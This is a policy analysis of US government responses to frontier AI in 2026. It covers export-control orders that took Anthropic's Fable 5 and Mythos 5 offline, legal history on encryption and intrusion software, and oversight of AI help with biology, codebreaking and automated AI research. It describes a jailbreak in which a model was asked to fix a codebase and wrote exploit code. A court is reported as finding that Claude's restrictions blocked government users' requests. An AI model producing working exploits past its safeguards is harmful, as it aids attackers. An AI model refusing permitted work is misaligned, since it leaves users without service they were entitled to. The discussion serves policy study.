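If staff cuts have left CISA unable to check reports itself, it will have to borrow engineers from the NSA, who would then see every flaw that the separation rule was supposed to keep from them.

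## Export controls as the means of enforcement

The executive order of 2 June 2026 left releases up to the companies, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market. Export law is mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. It let the department act within hours, but it controls who receives something, while officials were worried about one of the models' capabilities.

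### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House.

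At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies could now access it. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The new letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards.

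Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### What the letter contained and what people say about its motive

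The government did not publish the letter, so the first commentators had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Bloomberg later obtained a copy. Its report, carried in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes a threat of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction that needed a licence: taking the models out of the United States, moving them between foreign countries, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. The restrictions would last until Commerce sent another letter.

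Lutnick gave no reason, but the jailbreak is the usual explanation. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It later found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

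Another possible explanation is concern about Chinese access. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A separate report suggested that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the report rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. Concern about China fits both the legal provisions Lutnick cited, which cover foreign military intelligence, and the decision to return Mythos 5 to American organisations first. It does less to explain why a better classifier on Fable 5 helped end the dispute.

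Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter went out, and Anthropic is the only public source for it.

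Some observers think the government wanted to punish Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that the charitable reading was an overreaction by officials to something they did not fully understand, and the uncharitable one was that they had been looking for an excuse. The uncharitable reading comes from a quarrel that began months earlier.

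### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the Department of War from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

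The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim" and notes that the measures barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports Lin's finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". Lin also found that they had no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model.

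On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation that was under way. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, which is lawful, and not for its views on AI regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

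Neither court decided why Commerce acted in June. Lin's findings make retaliation more plausible, as does Hegseth's claim that the export order proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. But only two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with them, to limit GPT-5.6, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic once it had changed its safeguards. Amazon's report probably explains the timing. The dispute with Anthropic may explain why officials sent it a legal order and OpenAI a request, but Anthropic's alleged refusal to withdraw Fable 5 may also explain the difference.

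### The case for acting quickly

Officials could reasonably have believed on 12 June that they had very little time. Fable 5 was already public, with the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Amazon had found a gap in those safeguards within days. If others had even a small chance of widening the gap, each day Fable 5 stayed on the market gave attackers more time to try. "You can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated," Hoefer writes, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Officials also had no other obvious way to order a withdrawal.

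Hoefer contrasts this reasoning with an incremental-risk approach, which counts only what a model adds to existing abilities, as a threshold tied to the best open-weight model does. The order looks weak by that standard because Anthropic reproduced Amazon's results on competing models, including Kimi K2.7 from China. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but anyone with Amazon's report can easily check the results. Stamos also found no evidence that Fable 5 had done anything that models already on sale could not.

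The order also hurt defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, then lost it days after getting an offer.

Urgency justifies a pause of a few days while experts examine a report, but not leaving the company without an explanation or a deadline. Stamos compared the case with the grounding of a Boeing aircraft, where the manufacturer knows why the regulator grounded it and what has to change before it can fly again.

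### Exports, deemed exports and "is informed" letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The blueprint for a missile part counts as technology even if it exists only as an email.

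Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, called a *deemed export*. If a company in Seattle shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer who has no permanent right to live in the United States, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because the engineer could take knowledge of the design home.

BIS normally writes rules that apply to everyone who sells an item. An *"is informed" letter* is a quicker method, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the method was already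 established by June, but that its breadth was unprecedented because the ban covered every foreign national in the world. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk. But the law firm finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

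The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section calls for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify those technologies. It is unclear which earlier identification, if any, the letter relied on.

### Whether a chatbot's reply releases technology

Even if Fable 5 is controlled technology, Commerce still has to show that letting someone use it counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control:

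| Target | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, its trained parameters | Good, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology | Foreign employees who handle them |
| Dangerous replies, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Arguable, if the reply is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get such replies |
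| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because BIS has usually treated online software as a service | Every foreign user |

The letter named the models themselves and covered their release to any foreign person, so in practice it applied to the last row. A user who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets text back and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" stretches the term considerably. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Mayer Brown adds that BIS took a similar position on cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June.

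Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Some of the original's ability then leaves the country even though the weights do not. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a release.

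The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can be automated and may be much cheaper than reconstructing a large program by hand. Still, it supports limiting bulk querying better than it supports banning a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

The government could also argue that some replies count as technology. A reply is plainly released to the person who reads it, so this argument avoids the difficulty about access. But Lutnick's letter did not mention replies or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

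The House seems to have thought existing law was inadequate. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. A court might treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", while the Harvard essay found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before the letter became public, and left open whether the letter covered only the weights or certain replies. The published text made the government's position harder to defend.

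### Why the order could not isolate hacking

Export law lets officials set controls mainly by item, destination, recipient and intended use. None of these corresponds neatly to one skill of a general model. The June order covered all of Fable 5 as a single item, so it treated all the model's uses alike.

The order barred a French pharmacist from using the model to translate a leaflet, but would have let a criminal with an American passport use it if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart. A foreign spy could still ask GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, for the same help Amazon had obtained. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the problem to an export control system that assumes a controlled item moves from one country to another, whereas with a hosted model only access crosses the border.

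A narrower order on the weights would have spared ordinary users, but as Rozenshtein points out, it could have denied access to foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company needed to repair the safeguards.

The easing of 26 June only listed organisations that could have Mythos 5, so it did not make the control any more specific to hacking. Anthropic's classifier did single out hacking, and it examines each request regardless of the user's nationality. The export order worked as leverage to get that change. Kessler was fairly open about this use of the law, telling Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

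Officials could have used export law to write something closer to a capability rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category, with technical parameters for the models of concern. BIS might then exempt providers that block requests for exploits and watch for bulk querying. Companies would know in advance which safeguards to build, and people with harmless uses, such as a pharmacist who needs a translator, could keep their access. BIS would still need a court to accept that remote use is an export.

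### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

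Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export act. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model. Its complaint added that the model's replies are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from control under the law behind most economic sanctions. That protection helps Legion only if the government relies on the sanctions law, but Lutnick had cited the export act.

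Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and there is no known ruling on whether the order was lawful. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is no order left to cancel. Legion could argue that the government might impose similar controls again and withdraw them just as quickly, which judges sometimes accept as a reason to let a case continue. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would probably have to show that Commerce acted entirely outside the act or violated the Constitution.

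### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, and courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is a rule that newspapers need an official's permission to print. The danger is that the public never sees what officials suppressed and so cannot judge whether the officials were right.

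Prior restraints can be lawful, but the government has to overcome a heavy presumption against them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing system to decide quickly, to give the applicant prompt access to a court and to make the censor prove its case there. Courts also want standards definite enough to stop officials from favouring speech they like. The June letter would do badly against these requirements because it ran "until further notice" and included no standard that Anthropic could meet.

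Whether the doctrine applies is less certain. The digital rights group EFF argues that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns as older controls on encryption, because people need such tools to communicate and share knowledge. The government would probably answer that it was regulating what a tool does, as it does with lock picks. An exploit that takes over a computer is useful because a machine runs it, even if no one reads it. An explanation of how a flaw works looks much more like speech. Fable 5 produced both exploits and explanations.

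The government could also argue that the letter restricted only foreigners, and that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive information, and officials could easily have foreseen that the company would have to cut off Americans too. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when the First Amendment covers computer code, so lawyers on both sides look to an argument that began in the 1990s.

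### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption software as a weapon, and exporters needed a licence for it. The purpose was to keep foreign governments and criminals using codes the NSA could break.

Regulators had an advantage that they lack with hacking, because one number roughly captures the strength of a good cipher. If a key is *n* bits long, an attacker may have to try up to

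2ⁿ keys

to read the message. The government generally let companies export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A computer that tests a million keys a second gets through them in 13 days, and a thousand such computers need less than 20 minutes. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long.

This threshold was far more exact than any hacking benchmark, but it still restricted defenders too, because a foreign bank needed strong keys for the same reason as a foreign spy. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used borrowed computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. Some of the weak ciphers stayed in software long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using them.

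The definition also produced strange results in borderline cases. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book containing printed encryption code, but not of a disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials said this required a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. During the case, the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. A federal appeals panel still ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not challenge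 a refusal in court.

Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appeals ruling on the constitutional question. In 2000, however, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

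The panel's reasoning also applies only partly to AI. The panel protected source code because cryptographers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. The argument is stronger for the model's replies, which people read, and for research on the model.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology and control their export under their own laws. In December 2013 it added tools connected with "intrusion software" because members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents.

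The drafters defined intrusion software by what it does. It avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and it either takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving the software itself uncontrolled.

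This did not work well because the definition did not distinguish spyware companies from security researchers who want to prove that a flaw is real. Both find a way around a protection, make the program follow new instructions and write down how they did it. The spyware company then sells the result to a secret police force, while the researcher sends it to the software's maker.

BIS published a draft American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Researchers objected that they might need permission to explain a flaw to a foreign software maker or, under the deemed-export rule, even to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. A licence can take weeks, during which the flaw remains unfixed. After more than 250 comments, most of them critical, BIS dropped the draft, and the United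 States went back to its partners to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the group exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting flaws to those who can fix them) and "cyber incident response" (helping victims of an attack). The American rule that followed took effect in March 2022 and lets companies send many of these tools to most countries without an individual licence, but keeps tighter limits on exports to certain government customers and hostile states.

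The revision kept the description of the capability but also took the user's purpose into account. This made the rule much safer for defenders, but getting from the first agreement to a working American rule took more than eight years, far longer than the few months between generations of AI models.

The negotiators' experience also helps show what went wrong in June 2026. Amazon's technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which is the kind of work they had learned to protect. But an exemption based on purpose is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a maintainer and an attacker can type the same request. The provider has to find out who is asking or block both.

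## Applying the method to biology, codebreaking and automated AI research

The June order names only hacking, but Dean Ball expected the list of risk categories to grow, and by December 2026 the NSA had reportedly asked AI companies to hold back work on codebreaking. An approach designed for hacking may suit other capabilities badly. Targeted oversight works best under five conditions:

1. Misuse could cause severe harm, enough to justify delaying a useful product.
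2. Testers can measure the capability before release, and the score is a reasonable guide to the harm.
3. Developers can restrict the capability without spoiling the model for ordinary work.
4. Few legitimate users need the capability at once, so a delay costs little.
5. Nobody can already get an equally capable model for free.

Even hacking does not meet all the conditions, since it is hard to separate from ordinary coding and defenders want the strongest models immediately. A capability can therefore miss some conditions and still deserve oversight, though perhaps of a different kind.

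### Biological thresholds in company and government rules

An engineered virus could kill millions of people, so biology meets the condition on harm. AI developers already have biological thresholds in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version of its policy, for example, Anthropic would add safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its High level at meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its Critical level included helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

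Words like "significantly" leave much to the developer's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

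So far, companies have mostly added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Adding safeguards when results are unclear is a sensible way to use an unreliable test.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which was in force only briefly, defined dangerous AI models by abilities such as helping non-experts with biological and other weapons or automating vulnerability discovery. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

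The lower threshold made sense because specialised models need much less computing power. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. However, the biological threshold did not apply to a chatbot that had learned virology from textbooks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is little evidence of how well it worked.

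### How much models help novices

The best evidence on practical help from AI comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

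The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even this difference could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Too few people finished the workflow for the trial to detect a modest effect on completion.

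AI looks much more helpful on problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

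The contrast between the two studies makes it hard to set a biological threshold. A hacking test can end with the model taking over a machine, but no responsible tester will let a novice make a weapon, so every biological test has to use a substitute task. Computer-based problems probably overstate the danger because they don't test the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Laboratory trials are more realistic but slow. This one ran in the summer of 2025 and appeared in February 2026, and its results are a poor guide to the much stronger models of December 2026.

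Dangerous biological knowledge is easier to separate from a model's other abilities than hacking skill is. Few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a developer can try to leave it out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered such material from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model's other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and it resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. But the model was very small by current standards, and it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

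Delayed access to a model also does less harm in biology than in cybersecurity. A vaccine laboratory that needs a restricted model can usually apply and wait a few weeks, but a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack can't.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus needs physical materials as well as advice, which gives governments another point of control. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. The 2023 executive order led to rules under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules.

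Suppose 100 people try to make something dangerous, and 5 would succeed without AI and 7 with it. If screening stops four out of five of those who would otherwise succeed, the numbers fall to 1 and 1.4, so AI adds 0.4 successful attempts instead of 2. Screening also works against people who use an open-weight model or no model.

But AI can also help people get around screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. A buyer can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A legal duty on every supplier to screen orders would therefore probably protect people better than a slightly stricter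 threshold for models.

### Anthropic's lattice results

Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a model that finds a quicker method can make the encryption unsafe. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published results of this kind from unreleased Claude models on 30 November 2026.

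The results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard lattice problems and should withstand the quantum computers that could one day break older methods. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign files and messages. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but gives attackers more to exploit.

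Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these structured lattices. For a fixed number of structured blocks, its cost grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. This is much slower than exponential growth. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. An exponential cost of 2^n would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

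However, the attack needs far too much computation to be practical at the sizes people actually use. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far less computation, and even they are well beyond practical reach. The new attack's advantage also appears only as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to become stronger.

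The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. It also noted that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. NIST (2026) assessed the research and said it remained confident in its standards.

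Anthropic shared the results with members of the panel on 16 November. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it also showed the results to the US government before publication. There is no public sign that officials withheld anything. Outside experts had two weeks to judge whether the results created an emergency, and after that anyone could check the mathematics.

### The unpublished weaknesses

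Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre had learned of it through classified channels, and referred questions to the NSA about who made the discovery and why the details were secret.

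On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

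The US government may have gone well beyond giving advice. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News and based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

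The NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, which fits the sources' account better than the NSA's denial. One source said a pause at Anthropic began in October, but the company published the lattice results in November, so any pause must have allowed some exceptions.

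The case for secrecy is stronger for attacks on encryption than for most software flaws. A software maker may be able to write a patch in weeks, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up their plans to replace their own encryption, but still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A short hint might also be enough for another mathematician to reconstruct an attack.

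But people who run computer systems need to know what to replace first, and neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that RSA, another common method, was affected too. Foreign codebreakers can read the same guidance Valsorda did, so withholding the names probably protected little.

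Soghoian wants NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, to replace the NSA as the government's voice. The NSA's conflict of interest is at least as serious with encryption as with software flaws, because a spy agency can record messages for as long as people use a weak method, and read them later. There is no public evidence that the NSA delayed disclosure for this reason, and its call for a faster switch goes against that interest.

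A release threshold suits codebreaking poorly. Testers can check an attack after a model has found it, but they cannot reliably estimate how likely the model is to find another. Skill at codebreaking is also hard to separate from skill at mathematics, so a model held back for codebreaking may be the one that mathematicians most want. Once someone has written an attack down, restricting the model that found it achieves little.

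Rules for reporting and disclosing findings would address the danger better. They could specify who must receive a finding, how long it may stay secret and when the public will at least learn which algorithms to replace. They should leave companies free to continue the research, because people trust encryption only after many attempts to break it have failed. The panel asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break as well as which they had broken. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates.

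### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress in every other hazardous capability. METR, which had access to internal data, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

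Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the overall pace of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A forecast is a reasonable trigger when waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but it is hard for a regulator to check.

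It is difficult to measure the effect of automation because a faster assistant does not speed up the whole of research equally. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose programming takes half of a laboratory's research time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The laboratory then advances only about 1.8 times as fast, because it still has to wait for people to make decisions and for experiments to finish. AI could be writing nearly all of the code at that point, so a threshold based on the share of AI-written code would be a poor measure of the danger.

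The point at which automated AI research begins is even harder to identify. An engineer might ask a model to fix a bug in a training program, and later let it try a hundred settings overnight and keep the best. A year later the model might propose experiments, run them and use the results to train its successor. At each stage the engineer is doing AI research with a somewhat more independent tool. The company also uses its current research assistant to do the AI research that produces a better one. A limit on automated AI research would restrict how a developer improves any model, whereas a limit on hacking would in principle leave the developer free to improve a model in other ways.

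Delaying public release would not help much, because the developer's own staff use the model first and may gain the most from it. A delay could even increase their lead over everyone else. Oversight therefore has to examine how the company works internally.

### Confidential reports and a proposed ban

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that large AI developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research. They would also have to report any major change within four business days of discovering it. The quarterly reports would cover the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person has examined. They would also describe whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work and can step in before anyone uses it.

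This would let officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, so companies would have less reason to avoid looking for signs of acceleration. The public would get an annual report on the whole industry, along with summaries on safety and human oversight.

Still, companies would have to decide what counts as autonomous work, and officials would need enough expertise to challenge them. Foreign spies would also be very interested in the reports, which would show how the leading laboratories speed up their research.

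In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

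Supporters of a ban can argue that a quarterly report might reveal runaway progress only after it has begun. But even the narrower ban, read literally, could cover an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in a training program. Lawmakers could instead prohibit AI systems from starting or changing another system's training without a person's approval. Inspectors would then need to check that the person understood what they were approving and didn't simply click a button. That would require the kind of access ARI proposes, and probably more of it.

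### The four capabilities compared

The last row gives the point at which oversight seems most useful for each capability.

| Condition | Software hacking | Biology | Codebreaking | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Yes | Yes, possibly millions of deaths | Yes, if an attack becomes practical | Possibly, by speeding up other dangers |
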